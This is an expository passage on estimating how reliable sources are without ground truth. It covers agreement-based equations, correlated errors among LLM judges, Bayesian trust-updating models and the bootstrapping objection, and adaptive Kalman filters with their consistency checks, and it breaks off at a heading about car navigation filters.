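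The formula can produce impossible results, which Corrada-Emmanuel uses as warnings that the sources are not independent. For example, if Ana copies Ben on half the nights and Cal copies him on the other half, the three-source equations give Ben an accuracy of 106%. Comparing each source with the majority vote never gives such a warning, because the results always lie between 0% and 100%.

But a possible result can still be wrong, as Cal's occasional copying showed. In tests on three datasets, some trios of classifiers that passed the checks gave estimates within about 1% of the truth, but even small correlations remained a problem. The estimates are most sensitive to shared errors between two sources when the third is close to guessing. In the simple equations, this is because the system divides by a number close to zero.

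### Testing for shared errors

With three volunteers, the equations have as many unknowns as agreement rates, so there is no spare information to test independence. A fourth volunteer, Dee, raises the number of pairs to six but adds only one unknown. If all four err independently, then

$$c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24} = c_{14}c_{23},$$

because each product equals $a_1a_2a_3a_4$. Let Dee be right 75% of the time and let Cal copy every report from Ben. The first two products are then 0.144 and the third is 0.40. The mismatch shows that somebody shares errors, either Ben and Cal or Ana and Dee. A fifth independent volunteer settles which, because Ben and Cal will fail the test in every group of four that includes them both.

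*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) turns this comparison into a score for every pair of sources. The method adds up the mismatches over all sets of four sources that contain the pair, then groups sources with high mutual scores. The model assumes that the members of a group are imperfect copies of one hidden source, and that the hidden sources err independently. The system runs the estimation twice, first to infer what each hidden source reported and then to infer the truth from those reports.

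Their main test used many laboratories' programs for detecting cancer mutations, with over 100,000 possible mutations in each dataset. The table gives the balanced error, which is 100% minus the balanced accuracy.

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Estimated error rates, assuming independence | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| True error rates, assuming independence | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
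| Estimated groups and error rates | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Knowing the programs' true error rates did not help if the system still treated the programs as independent. Grouping them helped, although on the second dataset the best single program still beat the combination. Jaffe and colleagues also simulated 20 sources with one correlated group. Their method came close to the best possible result when the group had up to six members, but did worse with larger groups because it could no longer identify them reliably.

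No test of this kind can detect an error that all the sources share through a common origin. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all get their information from the regional bulletin and pass it on correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The pairs will agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of nights, as in the first example, but the system will have measured how accurately each person repeats the bulletin. If the bulletin is right only 60% of the time, their true reliabilities are 58%, 56% and 54%. Adding more volunteers who read the same bulletin does not help, because the products still match.

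The four-source test can also miss shared difficulty. Suppose four volunteers are each right 90% of the time on clear nights but can only guess in fog, which covers a quarter of nights. They are right 80% of the time overall, but the equations give 85%. The fog affects every pair equally, so the three products still match. The system could detect the shared difficulty only from how often all four volunteers agree, which takes more data.

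| Assumption | What the reports alone can show |
|---|---|
| No pair of sources shares errors | Testable with four or more sources, if enough of the others are independent |
| The sources do not all depend on one origin | Nothing |
| Most sources beat chance | Nothing, because the mirror-image solution fits equally well |
| All questions are equally difficult | Partly testable, from how often four or more sources agree |
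| Reliability stays constant | Changes in agreement are visible, but more agreement can mean better reports or more copying |

### Adding outside knowledge

A little outside knowledge can replace some of these assumptions. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, borrows two such methods from medicine, where researchers often have to assess a diagnostic test without a perfect one to compare it with. Two tests on one group of patients give four counts, which are too few to determine two sensitivities, two specificities and the frequency of the disease. Researchers can supply the missing information with prior distributions based on earlier studies. They can also run both tests on a second group in which the disease is more or less common, which is enough if the tests' error rates are the same in both groups and their errors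 are independent.

Logical relations between questions provide another check. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to NELL, a system that learned facts from web pages. Its classifiers decided, for example, whether a phrase named a city or an animal. Nothing is both, so if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. Similarly, every cat is an animal. The method expresses these relations as weighted rules and finds the error rates and answers that violate the rules least. The rules can also help exclude the mirror-image solution, in which every answer is reversed. Most phrases name neither a city nor an animal, so reversing the answers would put them in both categories.

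On two sets of NELL categories with such rules, the error in the estimated error rates was smaller than with the next-best method, by over a third on the first set and by 38% on the second. On 15 categories tested without any rules, the Dawid–Skene model's error was about 15 times as large as that from counting each source's votes against the majority, but on brain-scan data it did better than counting votes. A more detailed model therefore does not always give better reliability estimates.

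### Panels of language models

Researchers now apply these methods to language models that judge the output of other AI systems. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared several ways of combining scores from five such judges, measuring how closely each method's ranking of texts matched the ranking from human ratings. With the full datasets, the Dawid–Skene model beat a plain average on all three tasks. On news summaries, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.555, against 0.521 for the average. With only 50 items, the advantage nearly disappeared on summaries, and the average did slightly better on translations. A five-point scale requires 25 entries in each judge's error table, and with 50 items, most entries rest on fewer than five observations.

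AGORA instead estimates one quality value per item and, for each judge, a sensitivity to quality and the thresholds between its ratings. On a five-point scale, it needs only five numbers per judge. Its correlation on summaries was 0.556 using the full dataset and 0.550 using 50 items. Ahn also compared the weights AGORA gave to 14 judges with how well each judge matched the human ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across tasks, so the weights are a useful guide to which judges are better, but they are not calibrated probabilities of being right.

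The forecast combination puzzle raised the question of when weights are worth estimating. Ahn found a partial answer that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. The weights helped more when judges differed widely in how much they agreed with the rest of the panel. In one test, when Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain average became much worse, but AGORA's accuracy hardly changed. However, random judges are relatively easy to detect because they don't agree with anyone.

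Judges that make the same mistakes are a more serious problem, and they appear to be common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used trusted labels to identify each judge's errors. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, ten judges with this correlation provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although they come from different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main dataset, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

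Correlations this high would make the three-source equations badly overestimate accuracy. If three judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree so often that the equations put their accuracy at 97%, which implies less than half their true error rate. On a second dataset, about safe and unsafe answers, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.60. For three equally accurate judges with those figures, the equations give 91%.

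Shared errors are hard to avoid by choosing judges from different companies. On the main dataset, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the amount of independent evidence from 1.9 to 3.8 judges' worth. But the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

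Some newer methods try to allow for shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the dependence between judges, which the Dawid–Skene model assumes does not exist. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates the risk that an individual verdict is wrong, and reports that its method is better than others at finding errors on which most judges agree. Neither method uses trusted labels, so both could still miss an error that every judge shares.

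Even trusted labels bring limited improvement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that established ways of combining judges, given the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between a real panel and one with independent errors. The best single judge did better than the whole panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting method. When they used 100 such examples to choose a method for each of eight fact-checking datasets, the result was a plain majority vote every time.

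## Simulations of agents that judge sources by their own beliefs

Belief-based updating judges a source by whether its reports fit what the system already believes, so it needs neither outcomes nor a second source. Each report changes the system's belief in the claim and its *trust*, meaning its current estimate of the source's reliability.

Most work on this method comes from philosophers and psychologists who study testimony. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best-known models. Both apply Bayes' rule, but they define an unreliable source differently.

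### The Bovens–Hartmann model

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published their model in 2003. It allows only two kinds of source. A perfect source always reports the truth, while a random source says yes with a fixed probability $g$, whatever the truth is. Let $h$ be the system's belief that the claim is true and $r$ its trust, here the probability that the source is perfect. The total probability of a yes is $hr + (1-r)g$, because a perfect source says yes only if the claim is true. After a yes, the new values are

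$$h' = \frac{h\,[\,r + (1-r)g\,]}{hr + (1-r)g}, \qquad r' = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)g} .$$

Suppose the system gives a flood a probability of 0.1, trusts the warden at 0.5, and assumes that a random source reports a flood half the time. The probability that the warden reports a flood is then $0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30$. After such a report, the system's belief in a flood rises to $0.075/0.30 = 0.25$ and its trust in the warden falls to $0.05/0.30 \approx 0.17$. Trust falls by this much even if the warden is a perfect source and there is a flood.

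The second equation implies that a yes raises trust only if $h$ is greater than $g$. With $g$ at one half, a source gains trust when it reports something the system already rates as more likely than not, and loses trust otherwise. A source that specialises in rare but real events therefore loses trust each time it reports one.

### The Olsson model

Erik Olsson's model of 2011 allows every degree of reliability, from a source that is always wrong to one that is always right. The system holds a probability distribution $\tau(x)$ over the source's reliability $x$, and its trust is the mean of that distribution, $m$. After a yes,

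$$h' = \frac{mh}{mh + (1-m)(1-h)}, \qquad \tau'(x) = \tau(x)\,\frac{xh + (1-x)(1-h)}{mh + (1-m)(1-h)} .$$

The first equation is Bayes' rule for a source that is right with probability $m$. The second shifts probability toward high reliabilities if the claim seemed likely, and toward low ones if it seemed unlikely. The simulations below start with the distribution $\tau(x) = 2x$, which has a mean of two thirds. With this distribution and a belief of 0.1, the warden's call raises belief to 0.18 and lowers trust from 0.67 to 0.55.

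If the system's trust in a source falls below one half, it treats the source as a likely liar and counts its reports as evidence for the opposite. The basic Bovens–Hartmann model can't do this, because its worst source is merely uninformative. Merdes and colleagues point out that a system with this ability can mistake an honest source for a liar, and that the system's prior belief can determine whether a report counts for or against the claim.

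### Repeated reports from one source

Both models start by treating the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source as independent, but after the first call they are linked. In the Bovens–Hartmann example, a system that then learned the warden was perfectly reliable would be certain of a flood. A system can preserve this link by storing the probability of each combination of the claim's truth and the source's reliability. Or it can store only its updated belief in the claim and its updated trust in the source, and treat them as independent again when the next report arrives. The table shows the system's belief in a flood if the warden calls three times to report one.

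| Method | After 1 call | After 2 calls | After 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovens–Hartmann, joint probabilities | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Bovens–Hartmann, step by step | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Olsson, joint probabilities | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Olsson, step by step | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the third call lowers belief because the second call has brought trust down to 0.47, so the system now treats a flood report as weak evidence that the bank is dry. This doesn't happen with joint probabilities, and the order of the reports doesn't affect the result.

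Joint updating is the correct use of Bayes' rule, but it depends more heavily on the model's assumptions. A perfect source never contradicts itself, so in the Bovens–Hartmann model a single "no" among the calls would permanently cut trust to zero and return belief to 0.1. Both models also assume that a source's errors or guesses are independent from one report to the next. A warden who has mistaken mist for water will probably repeat the mistake, so his consistency is much weaker evidence than the table implies.

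Merdes and colleagues consider step-by-step updating practically unavoidable for real agents, who cannot foresee what a source will later report and would otherwise have to remember every report and recalculate. That seems too pessimistic for a computer tracking one claim, because the joint probabilities already contain everything relevant from past reports. Joint updating becomes much harder when many sources report on many related claims. Olsson's simulations of networks of communicating agents used the step-by-step method, as did the simulations below.

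### Does updating trust make beliefs more accurate?

Hahn and colleagues tested whether an agent that uses the Olsson model ends up with more accurate beliefs than one that never revises its trust. According to Merdes and colleagues, each simulated agent received ten reports from one source about one yes/no claim. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and did the same for the *base rate*, the share of runs in which the claim was true. They ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. The agents started with a trust of about two thirds and, in the first set of runs, gave the claim an initial probability of 0.5. The researchers scored each agent's final belief by its squared error, which is 0 if the agent is certain and right, and 1 if it is certain and wrong.

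The fixed-trust agent's error can be calculated exactly. With a trust of two thirds, each yes doubles its odds on the claim and each no halves them. The comparison below gives the average squared error after ten reports for this agent and for an ideal agent that knows the source's true reliability.

| True reliability of the source | Error with trust fixed at 2/3 | Error when the agent knows the reliability |
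|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.013 |

Underestimating a good source adds almost no error. Trusting a source that reports at random is worse than ignoring it, since an agent that kept its belief at 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. A source that is usually wrong leaves the agent nearly certain of a falsehood, while the ideal agent reverses that source's reports and learns as much from them as from the good source's.

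Hahn and colleagues found that the agent that updated its trust performed much like the one with fixed trust across the whole range of source reliabilities. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports that the updating agent did slightly worse when the sources' reliability was well above chance. Merdes and colleagues then added an agent that applied the Bovens–Hartmann model step by step, and its accuracy was almost identical to that of the Olsson agent.

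None of the agents could detect a liar they initially trusted. Suppose the river is within its banks and a source that always lies reports a flood three times. An Olsson agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 in the flood and a trust of 0.67 in the source raises its belief to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.90. Its trust stays at 0.67 after the first report, then rises to 0.70 and 0.75. Each lie makes the next one seem more plausible, and the agent trusts the source more for agreeing with a belief that the source created. Starting with a trust of exactly 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because an Olsson agent then learns nothing about the claim from a report.

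### When background knowledge helps

In a second set of runs, the agents knew the base rate and used it as their starting belief. The Bovens–Hartmann model shows why this helps. Suppose floods occur on 10% of nights, the system knows this, and its trust in the warden is 0.5. A report of a dry bank then raises trust to 0.64, and a report of a flood cuts it to 0.17. A perfect warden reports a flood on 10% of nights and a random one on 50%, so after one report the average trust is 0.60 for a perfect warden and 0.40 for a random one. If the system instead gave floods a probability of 0.5 every night, trust would stay at 0.5 whatever the warden reported.

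Wrong background beliefs can instead make the system trust a random source more than a perfect one. If the system assumes that floods occur on 10% of nights but they actually occur on 90%, its average trust after one report falls to 0.21 for a perfect warden and 0.40 for one who reports at random.

In the simulations with known base rates, the Olsson agent's average trust after ten reports came close to the source's true reliability when the base rate was near 0 or 1. With sources that were usually wrong, its beliefs were noticeably more accurate than those of the Bovens–Hartmann agent or the agent with fixed trust, although large errors remained over much of the range. But with highly reliable sources and extreme base rates, it did worse than both, and worse than an Olsson agent that did not know the base rate. Merdes and colleagues also compared it with an agent that ignored all reports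 and always answered with the base rate. At extreme base rates, the belief-based agents behaved almost the same way as that agent.

This happens in the warden's three calls because the system correctly believes that floods are rare, so it loses trust in a perfect source on exactly the nights when the source has something important to report. Good average trust across all nights is of little use if a flood-warning system dismisses the warden during a flood.

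In the notes to the simulation code for *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes (2018) concludes that the strategy can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically under unfavourable conditions. The results suggest that the background knowledge must also make some reports clearly more likely than others, and that there must be a real chance that the source is poor, because with a good source the fixed guess is already close to the best possible.

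### How errors develop over time

Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 steps. The claim was always true, and every agent started with a belief of 0.5 and a trust of about two thirds. In each step, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving its own evidence. An agent that was more than 80% certain also had a 25% chance of communicating with its neighbours. They ran the simulation with and without communication, and with fixed and revisable trust, 100 times for each level of evidence reliability.

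When the evidence was 66% reliable, the agents that both communicated and revised their trust moved towards the truth fastest, and after about 20 steps they had the highest average belief in the true claim. Communicating agents with fixed trust came second and isolated agents last. Later, the fixed-trust agents overtook those that revised their trust. Revisable trust had split some groups into camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite, and these splits were normally permanent. With very reliable evidence, the camps did not form, and the agents that revised their trust reached the truth sooner. When the evidence was only 33% reliable, average beliefs moved towards the false answer.

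According to von Sydow and colleagues, isolated agents with fixed trust should eventually do best whenever the evidence is better than chance, because their beliefs don't affect their trust. This follows from the mathematics for fixed trust, but they did not run the simulation long enough to observe it. Their measure, the average distance between belief and truth, also favours the early leaders. Squared error would more heavily penalise groups in which some agents were nearly certain of the falsehood. The three researchers did not fully agree on how to interpret the result. Faster average improvement may be worthwhile when a decision is urgent, but only if the occasional group that settles on the wrong answer does little harm.

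### The bootstrapping objection

Jonathan Vogel had already described the underlying problem in a 2000 philosophy paper, *Reliabilism Leveled*. In his example, a driver trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it is reliable. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and used it to criticize reliabilism, the theory that a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge works, every step of the driver's reasoning appears to be reliable, so the theory seems to imply that she knows the gauge is reliable, even though she has no independent evidence for it.

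In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen argued that the objection also applies to any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. Requiring independent grounds for trusting a source first would block the driver's reasoning, but it threatens a regress, because whatever supports the gauge needs support of its own. James Van Cleve replied in 2003 that we may have to accept some knowledge of this easy kind, since the alternative is scepticism. Michael Titelbaum argued in 2010 that the driver's reasoning fails because the test could never have counted against the gauge, and a test that cannot fail should not raise anyone's confidence.

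Belief-based updating passes Titelbaum's test at first. The system can lose trust in the warden because it had a belief about floods before he called. This works only while that belief comes from somewhere other than the warden. In the liar example, the agent began with no belief of its own, and by the third report it was judging the source against the source's earlier reports.

In the Olsson model, suppose the system starts with a belief of 0.5 in a claim, uses joint probabilities, and receives thousands of reports about the claim from one source, 80% of which say yes. Either the claim is true and the source is right 80% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 20% of the time. Both explanations fit the reports equally well, like the mirror-image solutions for sources that agree with each other. The starting distribution for reliability makes 80% four times as probable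 as 20%, so belief in the claim settles at 0.8 and stays there however many more reports arrive. The system can learn from the record how consistent the source is, but its choice between an honest source and a dishonest one still depends on the trust it started with.

Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither model can bootstrap an accurate estimate of reliability when past outcomes are unavailable. The simulations add to the philosophical argument by measuring the damage, which is negligible with a decent source and nearly total with a dishonest one. They also show that independent knowledge as modest as a base rate can partly overcome this circularity.

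Judging sources by outcomes does not completely avoid the regress either. Von Sydow and colleagues observe that counting correct reports assumes outcomes are perfectly reliable, and that we infer even a pregnancy from other observations. The surveyor may misread the staff, but the reading still contains information that did not come from the gauge. The driver's record contains no such information.

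### From idealised agents to people

These simulated worlds are much simpler than the ones real systems work in. Each source has a constant reliability, errs equally often on true and false claims, and makes each error independently. Even the liar lies at a fixed rate, whereas a real deceiver could choose when to lie. The Hahn and Merdes simulations also limit the source to a single claim. A system that followed a source across hundreds of different claims, and had good independent beliefs about many of them, would have far more evidence of the source's reliability, so the results may understate how well belief-based updating could work for it.

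The simulations cannot show how often each case occurs in practice. The researchers space the sources' reliabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so almost half the sources are usually wrong, though such sources are probably rare in most settings. The agents also apply the equations without error and start from beliefs the researchers chose. Experiments are needed to test whether people or neural networks revise trust in this way, and whether they start from beliefs good enough for the method to work. Language models in particular may start from unreliable beliefs.

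There is good evidence that people do something similar. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, ran five experiments with short written scenarios. In one, Michael recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Some participants read that Michael was a clinical nurse specialist and others that he was a drug addict. They rated either the claim or the source from 0 to 10, before and after reading that Michael had made it.

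| What changed | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Rating of the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Rating of the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Rating of the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last figure in the second sample is inconclusive because its 95% range, −0.64 to 0.22, includes zero. The other changes were clearly different from zero. Collins and colleagues think the Olsson model fits better than the Bovens–Hartmann model, in which a useless source leaves belief unchanged, because unreliable sources lowered the ratings of claims. That inference is less secure than the ratings, because the question was how convincing the claim was, and someone may find a claim less convincing when it comes from a drug addict without thinking its opposite more likely.

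In the fifth experiment, which did not mention reliability, 416 participants rated a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. One group first read an expected claim from the same speaker, another read an unexpected one, and a third read no earlier claim. Ratings were 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Participants had evidently judged the speaker by the first claim and applied that judgement to the second, though the effect was modest.

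Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, studied what happens when several sources make the same surprising claim. With a starting belief of 0.3 in the claim and a trust of 0.5 in each source, the Bovens–Hartmann model predicts that trust in the first source will fall to 0.38 after its report. If two more independent sources agree, the model predicts that trust in the first source will rise to 0.53 after the second report and 0.61 after the third, because the claim seems less unlikely.

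The researchers asked 100 people how likely a stock market crash was within six months, and the average answer was 32%. Three economists then predicted the crash with complete certainty. Trust in the first economist fell after the first prediction and recovered as the other two agreed, although the first had said nothing more. By the end, participants trusted all three about equally. In a second scenario, biologists predicted growth in a salmon population that participants already thought likely, and trust rose only slightly.

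Participants then learned that the experts had all studied at the same school and used the same models. If the school had a bad reputation, both trust in the experts and belief in their claim fell sharply. If it had a good one, both fell less for the crash and hardly changed for the salmon. But a bad reputation is itself a reason to distrust the experts, so this result does not isolate the effect of their shared background. In a second experiment with another 100 people, Madsen and colleagues mentioned the shared school without saying whether it was good or bad, and participants again lowered their trust. Madsen and colleagues tested only whether trust moved in the predicted direction, so people may discount related sources by far too much or too little and still match the model's prediction.

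## Tests of tracking filters that estimate sensor noise

A tracking filter checks each sensor's readings against the filter's own predictions, so it has the same circularity problem as the simulated agents. When a reading and a prediction disagree, either could be wrong. But a filter receives a long series of readings, and the pattern of disagreements over time can often show which is wrong. Engineers also have standard ways to check whether a filter's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

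### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Rudolf Kalman described the most widely used tracking filter in 1960. Suppose the flood-warning system has a single gauge with a noise variance of $R = 1$, and the river level changes each hour by a random amount with a variance of $Q = 0.5$, called the *process noise*. The last estimate was 30 decimetres, with a variance of 0.5. Each hour, the filter takes three steps:

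1. **Predict.** The river is as likely to rise as to fall, so the predicted level stays at 30. The variance of the prediction error is $P = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.
2. **Compare.** The gauge reads 33. The *innovation*, which is the reading minus the prediction, is 3.
3. **Correct.** The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction of the innovation called the *gain*, $K = P/(P+R)$. Here $K$ is 0.5, so the new estimate is 31.5. Its variance is $(1-K)P = 0.5$, and the cycle starts again.

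This is inverse-variance weighting, with the prediction in place of a second gauge.

An adaptive filter estimates $R$ as it runs. The innovation contains both the prediction error and the sensor's noise. If the two are independent, its mean square is $P + R$, so the filter can average the squares of recent innovations $\nu$ and subtract $P$:

$$\hat{R} = \overline{\nu^2} - P .$$

With only 20 innovations, this estimate is rough. Even if the filter's assumptions are all correct, about one estimate in thirty will be negative. A variance can't be negative, so designers usually set a lower limit. Averaging over more innovations helps, but it slows the filter's reaction, as happened with the sensor that broke. Some designs instead use a neural network to estimate $R$ from the raw sensor data.

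### Bad sensor or bad prediction?

The formula for $\hat{R}$ is only as good as the value of $P$ that the filter subtracts. Suppose the filter still assumes that $P$ and $R$ are both 1, but the mean squared innovation rises from 2 to 5. The gauge may have become noisier, so that $R$ is now 4. Or the river may have started to change faster than the filter assumes, so that $P$ is 4. The two explanations call for opposite responses:

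| Situation | $P$ | $R$ | Best gain | Estimate after a reading of 33 | Average product of successive innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the filter assumes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 0 |
| Noisier gauge | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Worse predictions | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 32.4 | +1.5 |

The figures for the noisier gauge apply just after the fault begins. If the fault persists, the bad readings also make the predictions worse, and the best gain settles near 0.3.

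The last column shows how to tell the cases apart. It assumes that the filter is still using a gain of 0.5. If the gauge gives a reading that is too high by chance, the filter raises its estimate too far, so the next innovation tends to be negative. If the river is rising faster than predicted, the filter corrects only half the gap, so the next innovation tends to be positive again. Writing $c_0$ for the mean squared innovation and $c_1$ for the average product of successive innovations, the river example gives

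$$P = c_1 + K c_0, \qquad R = c_0 - P .$$

For the noisier gauge, $P = -1.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 1$, so $R = 5 - 1 = 4$. For the worse predictions, $P = 1.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4$, so $R = 5 - 4 = 1$.

Mehra's *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering* (1970) developed the general form of this method. According to Mehra, the method requires that the readings eventually determine every quantity the filter tracks and that the process noise affect all of those quantities. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) reports that Odelson and colleagues gave counter-examples in 2006 showing that these conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary. In one counter-example, the filter tracks three quantities with two sensors.

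Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues (2020), in *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering*, showed that a filter can estimate all the unknown noise variances and covariances if and only if the innovations supply at least as many independent equations as there are unknowns. The counter-example has nine unknowns but only eight independent equations. If the designer knows that the process noises are independent, only six unknowns remain and the filter can estimate them all. In the paper's model, the filter can always estimate the sensor noise but may not be able to estimate the process noise.

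Unknown outside influences also make sensor noise harder to estimate, for example when someone opens a sluice gate and the flood-warning system has no record of it. Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs*, work out separate conditions for identifying the noise covariances of such systems.

All these methods assume that a sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, which is not true of a gauge that drifts slowly upwards. Its innovations tend to stay positive, as they would if the river were rising, so the filter raises the gain and follows the faulty gauge more closely. If instead a gauge's zero mark is 3 decimetres too high, the innovations look normal, because the filter predicts each biased reading from the biased ones before it.

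A second gauge helps with both problems, since the two gauges will disagree. It also gives another estimate of $P$. If the gauges' errors are independent, the product of their innovations at the same moment averages $P$, because the innovations share only the prediction error. Waves from passing barges would add to this average, and the filter would count them as prediction error.

### How much data the estimates need

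Zhang and colleagues tested their version of the correlation method on a simulated system with five tracked quantities and two sensors, taken from Mehra's paper. Both sensors had a true noise variance of 1. The table gives the range that contained 95% of the estimates over 100 runs.

| Readings per run | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 to 5.22 | 0.71 to 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 to 1.98 | 0.92 to 1.11 |

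The difference comes from how well the filter predicted each sensor's readings. The first sensor's innovations had a variance of about 65, with less than 2% of it from the sensor's own noise, while the second sensor's had a variance of 2.45, with about 40% from noise. A filter can therefore estimate a sensor's reliability well only if it already predicts that sensor's readings fairly accurately.

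Mehra's original method needed about 4,500 readings in this example before it reliably produced a stable filter, meaning one whose errors do not grow without limit. The newer method always produced a stable filter, but its estimates were much worse with fewer than 5,000 readings. A motion sensor that takes 200 readings a second collects 5,000 in 25 seconds, while an hourly river gauge needs about seven months.

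The newer method also goes through the stored data repeatedly. *A Single-Pass Noise Covariance Estimation Algorithm in Nonswitching Multiple-Model Adaptive Kalman Filters* (Kim, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that processes each measurement only once and allows for occasional jumps in the noise, so it is better suited to online estimation.

### The same confusion in animal learning

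Neuroscientists use the term *precision weighting* for the idea that the brain weights evidence by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use the Kalman filter to model how animals learn how much reward to expect. They call the gain the learning rate, process noise *volatility*, and sensor noise *stochasticity*. Their model estimates both kinds of noise from the pattern of rewards. In simulations, it estimated both correctly, raising its learning rate when volatility was high and lowering it when stochasticity was high.

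Piray and Daw then disabled one half of the model at a time. Without the ability to estimate stochasticity, the model treated random noise as change, so it learned faster when rewards became noisier, when it should have learned more slowly. Without the ability to estimate volatility, it treated change as noise and learned more slowly when it should have learned faster. Piray and Daw compare this with experiments in which healthy rats learned faster after a signal's meaning changed, while rats with damage to part of the amygdala learned more slowly. They also suggest that anxious people underestimate stochasticity and so react too strongly to chance events. The evidence for that is mixed. Some larger studies found higher learning rates in anxious people, but one earlier study found no significant overall difference.

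### Two checks on a filter's stated uncertainty

Engineers check a filter's stated uncertainty by comparing it with the errors that occur. The *normalised innovation squared*, or NIS, divides the square of each innovation by the variance that the filter expects for it. The *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES, does the same for the error in the final estimate. With a single quantity, they are

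$$\text{NIS} = \frac{\nu^2}{P+R}, \qquad \text{NEES} = \frac{(x-\hat{x})^2}{(1-K)P},$$

where $x$ is the true level and $\hat{x}$ is the filter's estimate. Both should average 1. As *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains, a value significantly above the expected average means that the filter is overconfident, and one significantly below it means that the filter is underconfident. Over 100 independent innovations, a correct filter's average NIS should fall between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time.

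The filter can calculate NIS from its own readings as it runs. NEES requires the true level. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that engineers can therefore compute NEES only in simulation or with a separate reference system. The surveyor's staff readings would provide that reference.

NIS can't show whether a filter has split the variance correctly between sensor noise and prediction error. Suppose the river has started to change faster, so that $P$ is 4 and $R$ is 1, but the adaptive filter keeps $P$ at 1 and raises $R$ to 4. The total is 5 either way, so NIS averages exactly 1. The filter now uses a gain of 0.2 and reports a variance of 0.8, while the actual variance is 2.6. These are the same figures as for the two gauges with swapped variances. NEES would average 3.25 and reveal the error.

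Many filters also discard readings that are far from the prediction, which is called *gating*. Gating removes the largest innovations and so lowers the average NIS. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) examines this effect. If a correct filter discards every innovation beyond two standard deviations, the rest have an average NIS of 0.77. An overconfident filter can therefore appear well calibrated because gating has removed the readings that would show its overconfidence.

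Robots that build a map while working out their own position on it are known to become overconfident. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) attributes this to filters that treat some readings as information about things the sensors can't measure. For example, a robot that measures only distances to nearby objects can't learn which way is north, but the approximations in its filter can still reduce its stated uncertainty about direction.

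### Tests on a car's navigation filter

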